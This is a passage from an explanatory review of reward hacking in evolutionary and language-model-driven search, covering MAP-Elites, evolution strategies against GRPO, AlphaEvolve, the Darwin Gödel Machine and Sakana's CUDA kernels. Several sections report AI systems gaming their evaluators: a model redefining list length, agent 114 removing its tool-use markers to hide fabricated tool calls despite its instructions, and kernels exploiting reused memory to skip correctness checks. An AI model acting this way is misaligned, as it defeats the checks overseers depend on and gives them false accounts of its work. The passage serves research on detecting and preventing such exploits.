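Experiments differ on how soon this matters. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), describing behaviour by four loosely related features gave relatively poor results in a task where robots shared a charging station. But when Lehman and Stanley described each maze robot by 200 positions along its path, or 400 numbers, novelty search did about as well as before. They attribute this to the algorithm trying simple networks first. The numbers were also closely related, since a robot's next position is always near its last. *Systematic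 Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) identifies both vast behaviour spaces and features unrelated to the task as causes of failure, and adds a fitness score to compensate.

*Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the results depend on what the person choosing the features believes about the problem. The maze experiments support this objection. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped, which is what matters for reaching an exit. When they instead described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. Robots in different corridors then counted as the same if they were equally far from the exit.

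Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, accept that the choice requires prior knowledge, but less than shaping a fitness function by hand does. The designer must know which features affect success, but need not know how.

### The best candidate of each kind

Novelty search has no reason to improve a behaviour once it has found it. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail, restores the fitness function but makes candidates compete only with others of their own kind. The researcher picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into ranges to form a grid. The program then works as follows:

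1. It creates random candidates, measures their scores and features, and keeps the best one in each cell of the grid.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
3. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches the copy's features, which may not be its parent's cell.
4. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise it discards the copy. Then it returns to step 2.

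A MAP-Elites grid sorted by height would have preserved Sims's best short creatures, because they would never have competed with the tall ones that fell over. The cells for tall creatures would still have held ones that fell over, because MAP-Elites does not correct the fitness score.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used the algorithm to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries. They scored each gait by its walking speed in simulation. The six features were the shares of time each foot spent on the ground, each rounded to one of five values, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the archive held roughly 13,000 gaits.

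When the real robot was damaged, it tried the most promising gait in the archive, used the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits, and repeated this until it found a gait that worked well enough. This typically took about eight trials and one minute with a leg shortened, unpowered or missing, or with two legs missing. The new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait on the damaged robot.

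One cell of the grid was for gaits in which each of the six feet touched the ground 0% of the time. The team assumed it would stay empty, but the algorithm found a gait for it. Lehman and colleagues report that a video showed the simulated robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial, so foot contact before the flip did not count.

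Lehman and colleagues class the elbow walk as a valid solution. The team that ran the experiment wanted as many ways of walking as possible, and a gait that needs no feet might help a robot whose feet are broken. Krčah used the height of the lowest block as a proxy for jumping. If the team had used zero foot contact for the same purpose, the elbow walk would have been an exploit.

The choice of features mattered less here than *Agent Spaces* might suggest. Cully and colleagues got qualitatively the same results when they repeated the work with six features drawn at random from a list of 63, although people had still written that list.

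### Archives in 2025 and 2026

In many recent systems, a language model writes the mutations and the parents come from an archive. OpenEvolve, released in 2025, uses a MAP-Elites grid as its archive. According to *GAE* (2026), the language model receives a parent program and some of the best other programs, then writes a changed version, which enters the archive only if it beats the program in its cell. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, also chooses parents from an archive.

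Researchers use such archives to produce different kinds of things. *RankEvolve* (2026) evolves algorithms for retrieving documents, and *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) evolves programs that shorten the text given to a language model. *DéjàQ* (2026) fills its archive with practice problems for training a model. *DEI* (2026) evolves programs that battle inside a computer's memory, and the researchers test them against human-written opponents that play no part in selection.

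These archives can be small. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) tests only 30 candidates per run and typically fills 15 to 20 cells. The archives also often sort programs by features that are easy to measure, such as code length or complexity. Programs that differ in these features can still do the same thing, so *SCOPE* (2026) compares its candidates by how they rank a fixed set of test cases. It also lets candidates compete on novelty only if they are already good enough, because novelty alone could preserve useless ones.

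*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on novelty alone. Language models that proposed more novel solutions did not get better final results. How often a model improved on the best solution so far did predict success. The study compared models and did not test archives, so it doesn't show that removing the archive would be harmless.

### Control without a fixed objective

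MAP-Elites and its recent descendants still use a score to judge quality. Some researchers want to build open-ended search, which would keep producing new and more complex things without a final target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, worry that designers would have little control over what such a search produced. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the methods described above.

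Ecoffet and colleagues are concerned that the designer's wishes affect the result of open-ended search only indirectly. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but does not design the products. With an ordinary fitness function, the designer tries to translate the goal into a score. In open-ended search, the selection rule is only a guess about which conditions will lead to something useful. The designer's goal normally includes avoiding harm, but a reward for novelty leaves that out. If no robot has yet driven down the stairs, the first one to do so earns a high score.

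They find mixed evidence on whether people can control open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that selection can reshape what an open-ended process has already made. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused widespread ecological damage. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that early constraints may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep updating them.

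Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that researchers could run with few resources, though they offer few confident recommendations. One experiment is to restart a search several times from the same intermediate point and see how much the outcomes differ. Another is to use novelty search to find as many different robot controllers as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because researchers usually find out whether a controller crashes by testing it.

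## Evolution strategies on a video game and on language models

Nearly every exploit described so far came from evolutionary search, and another training method might have avoided them. The main alternative for agents is reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Evolution strategies can be compared fairly directly with reinforcement learning, because both can train the same neural networks on the same scores.

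### Moving the parent

The modern versions keep one parent network and none of its offspring. In each generation, the program makes *N* copies of the parent, adds random noise to the weights of each, scores them, and shifts the parent towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i \qquad \text{where } Z_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average score}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

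Here *θ* is the parent's list of weights and *ε*ᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. Offspring *i* has the weights *θ* + *σε*ᵢ, so *σ* sets how far offspring differ from the parent. *R*ᵢ is its score, and *Z*ᵢ is that score expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below the population's average. The step size *α* sets how far the parent moves.

Suppose a robot has a single weight, a stride length of 0.50, with *σ* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.05. The figures are invented.

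| Offspring | Noise *ε* | Stride | Distance | *Z* | *Z* × *ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 0.60 | 4 m | +1.34 | 1.34 |
| B | +0.5 | 0.55 | 3 m | +0.45 | 0.22 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.45 | 2 m | −0.45 | 0.22 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.40 | 1 m | −1.34 | 1.34 |

The last column averages 0.78, so the parent's stride grows by 0.05 × 0.78, to about 0.54. The worst offspring affects the result as much as the best, because its bad score moves the parent in the opposite direction.

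Reinforcement learning usually adds noise to the actions by having the agent pick each one at random, according to probabilities that the network supplies. For a language model, an action is the next token, meaning a word or part of one. Evolution strategies add noise to the network's weights before the trial begins, which changes the whole strategy at once rather than one step at a time. The agent can then act without any randomness during the trial.

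### Two bugs in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (*Back to Basics*, 2018) used a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s to train networks with about 1.7 million weights to play eight Atari games from the screen image. Each generation had 798 offspring, each offspring played one game, and a weighted average of the best 50 became the new parent. The fitness function was the game's own score. They ran the method three times per game, for ten hours on 400 processors.

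One of the games was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. In one solution, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that these points were enough to win back the lost life. Lehman and colleagues wrote instead that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Either way, the agent could repeat the trick until time ran out.

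The other solution used a bug that nobody had reported. The agent completed the first level with a particular sequence of jumps, but the game did not move on to the second. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent gained points rapidly as it hopped around, seemingly at random. It scored nearly a million points, while the best previous score by a program was about 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Lehman and colleagues report that the developers of Q*bert, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug.

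The trick did not always work. When the researchers ran the same network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, 22 of the runs scored low, and the average score across all 30 was 263,242. The networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

The benchmark's goal is to maximise the score, and by that standard the million points are a record rather than an exploit. But researchers use Atari games to test whether a program can learn to play them, and an agent that never leaves the first level is poor evidence of that.

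Agents trained in other ways have found similar tricks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a reinforcement-learning agent described in *First return, then explore* (2020) learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, because losing one carried no penalty. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a new bug that a tree-search method found in the same game. An agent that jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key loses the key and collects a reward. The key later reappears, so the agent can repeat this forever. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to walk through a wall that the game's designers had forgotten to make solid.

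Earlier reinforcement-learning agents had played Q*bert without reaching such scores. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement-learning programs sometimes clip rewards, which limits how much any single event can count. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip them, and they noticed that their agents chased large rewards even at the expense of the game's main objective. Luck also mattered, since two of the three Q*bert runs missed the bug. Three runs of a newer evolution strategy from OpenAI, which averaged between 4,300 and 12,775, apparently missed it too.

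### Training a language model to answer briefly

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on language models. They applied evolution strategies to every weight in models with billions of weights, using only 30 offspring per generation. For each question, GRPO samples a group of replies from one model, compares each reply's score with the group's average, and adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better replies more likely.

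In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, to give shorter answers. For each question they wrote down the shortest correct answer, *s*, and scored a reply *y* by

$$R = -\left|\text{length}(y) - \text{length}(s)\right|$$

The score depends only on the number of characters. For the question "Solve: 3 + 5 =", the reply "The answer is 8." scores −15, while "8" and "%" both score 0.

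Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. Researchers commonly guard against this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its original behaviour. Qiu and colleagues saw the exploit only when the penalty was absent or small. They used no such penalty with evolution strategies, and the models did not produce nonsense in those runs.

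The drift figures below are KL divergences, which measure how much the probabilities of a model's replies have changed. Zero means no change. A token whose probability rises from 10% to 50% contributes about 0.81. The scores must have been rescaled, since the formula can't give a positive number, but higher scores are still better. Each ± value is the standard deviation across four runs.

| Method | Score | Drift | Nonsense seen in some runs |
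|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategies, *σ* = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategies, *σ* = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

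Evolution strategies reached similar scores with less drift and much less variation between runs. But the figures exclude models that exploited the score, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO models that did not. This exclusion probably explains why the row without a penalty shows less drift than the other GRPO rows.

The experiment was also very small. Qiu and colleagues trained on two questions and tested on eight. The table covers eight runs of evolution strategies. A method that produced nonsense in one run out of five would still have about a 17% chance of producing none in eight runs.

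GRPO can make an existing exploit much more common. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker accepted 69.5% of the starting model's answers, and 56.2% of those accepted answers were wrong. After GRPO had trained on just 320 responses, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, and 97.8% of those were wrong. The share of all answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The update rule for evolution strategies has no obvious safeguard against this, because *Z* also depends only on the checker's score.

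### Is a population average harder to exploit?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies resist exploits because they optimise a whole population, while reinforcement learning optimises a single model. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write the quantity being maximised as

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

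which is the average score of all the networks that random noise might produce from the parent. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the same objective. If a model that outputs nonsense scores 1.0 but its neighbours average 0.2, while a sensible model scores 0.9 and its neighbours 0.85, this average favours the sensible one. Qiu and colleagues expect exploits to be isolated in this way.

The Q*bert agent is a counterexample to the general claim, since an evolution strategy found that exploit too. The bug gave so many points that it did not have to work reliably. If one neighbour in twenty triggered it and scored a million points, and the rest scored nothing, the neighbourhood would still average 50,000, about twice the old record. In the conciseness task, "%" can only tie with "8", so a small difference in their neighbours' scores could decide between them. Averaging therefore offers some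 protection when an exploit scores about as high as the intended behaviour, but little when it scores far higher.

The Freiburg method, however, averaged only the top 50 of 798 offspring, so if a trick worked for about 6% of them, those offspring could fill all 50 parent places. It also weighted the 50 by rank, and its formula gave the best about 8% of the total weight whether it scored 30,000 or a million. That makes Q*bert an imperfect test of the explanation, but the rule that Qiu and colleagues used could be even more sensitive to a single very high score. If one of 30 offspring scores a million and the others all score the same lower amount, its *Z* is about 5.4 and each of theirs is about −0.19, so that one offspring largely determines which way the parent moves.

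A later result from the same laboratory complicates the explanation further. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained language models on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Partway through training, every offspring scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving.

This is possible because the parent's score doesn't appear in the update rule. In a model with billions of weights, random noise does damage in many directions at once, and every offspring suffers about the same amount. The remaining differences between their scores still show which directions help. If *Q* describes how sharply the score curves downwards around the parent, the average offspring scores

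$$F_\sigma(\theta) \approx F(\theta) - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(Q)$$

where tr(*Q*) adds up the curvature in all directions. Smaller noise produced offspring that did beat the parent, but training then went more slowly, because tiny irregularities in the score drowned out the differences between them.

In the formula, averaging subtracts a penalty from every solution, so it works against an exploit only if the score falls more steeply around the exploit than around the intended behaviour. One could test this by adding noise to a model that GRPO had taught to output symbols and to a well-behaved model, then comparing the drops in score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still has to be worked out.

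They also offer a simpler explanation, that the two methods add noise in different places. GRPO samples 30 replies to each of two questions at every update, or 60,000 replies over 1,000 updates. If the original model begins one reply in 10,000 with a stray symbol, GRPO will sample about six such replies even if training doesn't make them more common, and it can reward each one. In the evolution-strategy runs, the models always chose their most probable token, so a stray symbol could appear only if noise in the weights made it the most probable.

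This explanation fits the Q*bert result better. The million-point bug needed a long sequence of particular jumps, and a network whose weights have changed can carry out a new sequence consistently. Noise in the weights may make one-step exploits rarer and long ones easier to find. This is at most a tendency, since the reinforcement-learning agent in Montezuma's Revenge also learned to use its deaths as part of a longer plan.

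### Replications and forgetting

Other researchers have since repeated parts of the comparison, though on tasks with checkable answers and not on conciseness. Their results show how much depends on the way each team sets up the rival method. On Countdown, Qiu and colleagues had found evolution strategies well ahead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies with a different implementation of GRPO:

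| Model and team | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's accuracy on the Qwen model nearly quadrupled when another team ran it, so its nonsense answers in the conciseness experiment might also depend on the implementation.

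The newer studies also tested whether training damages a model's earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Evolution strategies move the weights much further than GRPO does, and most of that movement has nothing to do with the task. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, treat it as a random walk:

$$\text{distance}^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

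where *d* is the number of weights and *T* the number of updates. For their model of about 4 billion weights, with *α* = 0.00075, 100 updates and 30 offspring, this gives a distance of about 87. They measured 87.28. GRPO moved the same model by 1.00 and reached nearly the same accuracy on Countdown, 74.5% compared with 75.1%.

Abdi and colleagues found that a model trained on Countdown with evolution strategies lost about 10% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, relative to its best earlier result. The decline continued after the Countdown score had levelled off at around 200 updates. The GRPO model stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in a row. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies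 and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

Ba and colleagues dispute that large movement must cause forgetting. Their evolution strategies moved four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but performance on other tasks mostly held up. For three of the models, the chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose on average on tasks they had not trained on, while under GRPO it fell. Ba and colleagues attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting, since that team trained on only 200 examples and measured forgetting with one model and one test. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so their results are compatible with this explanation.

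A model forgets an old ability because the fitness function doesn't measure it, so selection does nothing to preserve it as the weights change. This isn't an exploit, because losing the ability doesn't raise the score. The low drift in the conciseness experiment is only partly reassuring, because Qiu and colleagues measured it on eight simple questions much like the two used in training. Hoy and colleagues likewise found less drift with evolution strategies than with GRPO on the first task they trained, 0.21 compared with 0.38. But when they then trained the model on mathematics, its answers to chemistry questions drifted by 0.62, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. Stopping after 100 updates per task instead of 300 prevented the sharpest losses on earlier tasks but left accuracy somewhat lower on each new one.

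## Language models that rewrite programs and agents under selection

Language models can write new lines of code, whereas GenProg could only delete code or copy lines from elsewhere in the same program. In the current form of evolutionary search, the model reads programs that have scored well and writes a variant, an automatic evaluator scores it, and an archive supplies the next parents. The model does the mutation and recombination, but it makes informed guesses instead of random edits. These guesses can improve a program much faster, but they can also exploit the evaluator in ways that random edits almost never would.

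### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a system in which a language model varies a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long.

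One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that takes up much of the computing time in science and AI. Multiplying two 4×4 grids normally takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and beat it for 14.

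Saving one multiplication matters because a large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of blocks, each block as a 4×4 grid of smaller blocks, and so on. For a matrix with *N* = 4ᵏ rows, the new method needs

$$48^k = N^{\log_4 48} \approx N^{2.792}$$

multiplications, compared with about *N*^2.807 for Strassen's. With 1,024 rows, that is about 255 million instead of 282 million.

This score is very hard to exploit. A multiplication method is a list of products and a rule for adding them up, so a computer can expand the algebra and confirm that the result is right for every pair of matrices. Passing this check proves that the method is correct, unlike passing GenProg's tests.

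Researchers can add an exact check at the end when the score is only approximate. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for a bound on how fast very large matrices can be multiplied. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, using ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds results. The researchers then recalculated the final bound in exact fractions, so rounding errors could not have produced it.

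### A list with a false length

Most problems lack such a complete check. Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on the results. They also ran into reward hacks, which Bäuerle and colleagues call a frequent failure pattern.

One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Suppose the task is to find as many points as possible that satisfy some rule, and the evaluator counts them by taking the length of the list. These programs are written in Python, which lets a programmer define a new type of list and choose the number returned as its length, so a list of ten points could be counted as a million.

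AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but it could exploit the function unchanged because the evaluator relied on code that came from the candidate. One remedy is to convert the candidate's output into plain numbers before scoring it, so that the output can't supply its own definition of length.

Before each experiment, a second AI system, the critique agent, reviewed the setup for patterns that had led to reward hacks. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective at catching common hacks, but others still emerged regularly once evolution began, as one would expect when the review takes place before any candidate exists. The study is based on interviews and logs and doesn't give a rate, so it can't show how many hacks the critique agent prevented.

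The mathematicians mostly found the remaining hacks by looking at pictures of the constructions and at how the score progressed, and they rarely read the programs. They would start a short run, see what it exploited, correct the evaluator and start again.

They also ran into the bootstrap problem. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few planes as possible, but the score didn't show whether AlphaEvolve was getting closer. The mathematician asked about partial credit, but pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them, so partial credit could lead the search towards good solutions to the wrong problem. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still ranking complete ones first.

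### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve a given problem, but the system that writes them stays the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of search to the system that writes the programs, in this case a coding agent. A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which includes its instructions, its tools for reading and editing files, and a procedure for using them. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the software and leaves the model unchanged.

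The archive starts with one simple agent. In each iteration, the system picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the records of its test results, proposes an improvement and makes it in a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive even if it does worse than its parent, as long as it can still edit code.

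The first agent could view or overwrite only whole files. Its descendants acquired tools for viewing particular lines and replacing short passages, made several attempts at each task, and used a language model to choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They then tested the best agents on tasks and models that had played no part in their evolution:

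| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, evolved on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, evolved on SWE-bench, with a newer model substituted | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled its score on Polyglot. It probably would not have done so if it had only learned to exploit SWE-bench's tests, so most of its gain on SWE-bench looks real. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a single file from scratch, so evolving on them may do little to favour the tools a large project requires.

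### A perfect score for hiding the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried to evolve a fix for a fault in the model they were using, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes fabricated tool use. For example, it would write a command to run tests, then a report that all of them had passed, without running anything.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software add markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point on each task for showing no sign of invented tool use. If it showed none, it could earn up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

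The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result, by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried methods such as deleting reports of tool use when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications.

When the researchers inspected agent 114, they found that it had stopped writing the markers to the log instead of solving the problem, although its instructions said not to change the markers. It recorded tool use under different names, so the checker found no markers whether or not the model was inventing results. A GenProg variant had earned a perfect score in a similar way, by deleting the files that held the correct answers.

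The comments in agent 114's code describe the change as a switch from text markers to a "structured format", which sounds like ordinary tidying. They don't show whether the language model meant to evade the check, but the score would have been the same either way. Ofria's digital organisms similarly passed their test without having any representation of it.

The agents could not see the checking code during this run. Zhang and colleagues report that such exploits were more frequent when the code was visible, but they don't say by how much. Hiding the code makes it harder to design an exploit, but an agent can still find one by accident. Keeping the logging somewhere the agents couldn't edit would have been safer. The researchers suggest a similar safeguard for future systems, an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

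In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turned test results into suggestions for the next change. Its successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets agents rewrite that procedure too. The methods for choosing parents and evaluating agents stayed fixed in the main experiments. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the agents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as in the earlier system. They also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, scoring 0.71 on unseen papers, compared with 0.63 for an existing AI reviewer.

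In another task, the hyperagents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on walking forward and were then tested on getting the robot's torso as high as possible. A hand-adapted version of the older system often wrote rewards that taught the robot to stand tall, while the hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught it to jump, which raises the torso higher. Krčah's motionless towers had exploited a similar measure that was meant to reward jumping. Here height was the stated goal, so standing tall was a weaker solution rather than an exploit. The hyperagents' median score was 0.372, compared with 0.348 for the adapted system, and the difference was not statistically significant.

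### GPU programs with impossible speeds

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). It starts from code written with PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, and looks for a faster version that gives the same output. Sakana AI said the evolved kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the originals, but outside analysts couldn't reproduce the gains.

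The company then issued a correction, which *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes. The company said that combining evolution with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, in *KernelBench v0.1*, lists a common exploit that shows how reused memory can defeat such a check. Suppose the evaluator first runs the original program and stores the correct answer. It then releases that memory and runs the new kernel, which happens to receive the same memory for its output. If the kernel does nothing, the old answer is still there, and the evaluator accepts it. The kernel's speedup is

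$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{time taken by the original}}{\text{time taken by the new kernel}}$$

so if the original takes a millisecond and doing nothing takes a hundredth of one, the kernel scores 100. An honest kernel has to do the calculation and can't come close.

That September, Sakana AI's researchers published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran their revised method on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark, and got an average speedup of 3.13×. When they left out the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49×. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50× to 120×. A few of these can distort an average. For example, 197 kernels averaging 1.49× and three scoring 100× would together average about 3×.

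The researchers also built a new benchmark that runs each kernel with several kinds of input, so that a kernel written for only one case fails. The old archive of about 30,000 kernels is still in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) compared newer methods with it, taking the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem, checking it for gaming, and moving on to the next fastest if it failed.

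### How one exploit takes over a lineage

An exploit does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single attempt, because the search can use it as a parent for new candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which evolved programs had to schedule 300 transactions for fast processing. One program scheduled only three and scored about five times the baseline. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score.

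The winning program used the exploit in only 3 of the 120 runs that the researchers checked. But people normally keep the best program from many runs, so one such run is enough to determine the result. When Oved and colleagues required every transaction to be scheduled, one search method's apparent advantage over programs written independently fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system for similar searches whose settings show how an exploit can take over a population. Vesper divides its population into five "islands" of up to five programs each, and 70% of the time it picks a parent from the top fifth of an island. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program. If that program is an exploit, it is the parent of about 70% of the island's new programs, and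 those that inherit the exploit displace the programs without it. After every 50 new programs, Vesper copies the highest-scoring ones to neighbouring islands. Separating the islands is meant to preserve variety, but this copying can spread an exploit to all of them.

Vesper therefore adds a detection step. After the evaluator scores a program, a second AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the score. Vesper doesn't use rejected programs as parents.

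Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on a standard puzzle, fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. They ran each setting twice. In some settings, the agents writing the programs could also look up earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Detection | History | Programs per run | Rejected as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
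| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Yes | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

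Without detection, the stronger model's highest recorded scores were above 10 billion. The researchers removed them by discarding everything above 3, which is safe for this puzzle. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π, and it follows that

$$\sum r_i \le \sqrt{26 \sum r_i^2} \le \sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$$

The stronger model's best result with detection only equals its results without it, so the scores don't support the claim by Ishibashi and colleagues that detection helped that model. One reason may be that the reviewing agent used part of a fixed budget, so each run produced fewer programs. Detection should matter more on problems where nobody knows the highest possible score, because a false result there might be mistaken for a discovery.

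They also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but the evidence comes from two models and one puzzle. The weaker model's count of zero exploits does seem to be genuine, because it produced no impossible scores even without a check for them.

A reviewer also becomes part of the selection rule. A program that exploits the score can still reproduce if it gets past the reviewer, much as Ofria's fast organisms could if they looked slow in the test.

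### Copying a cheat without inheriting it

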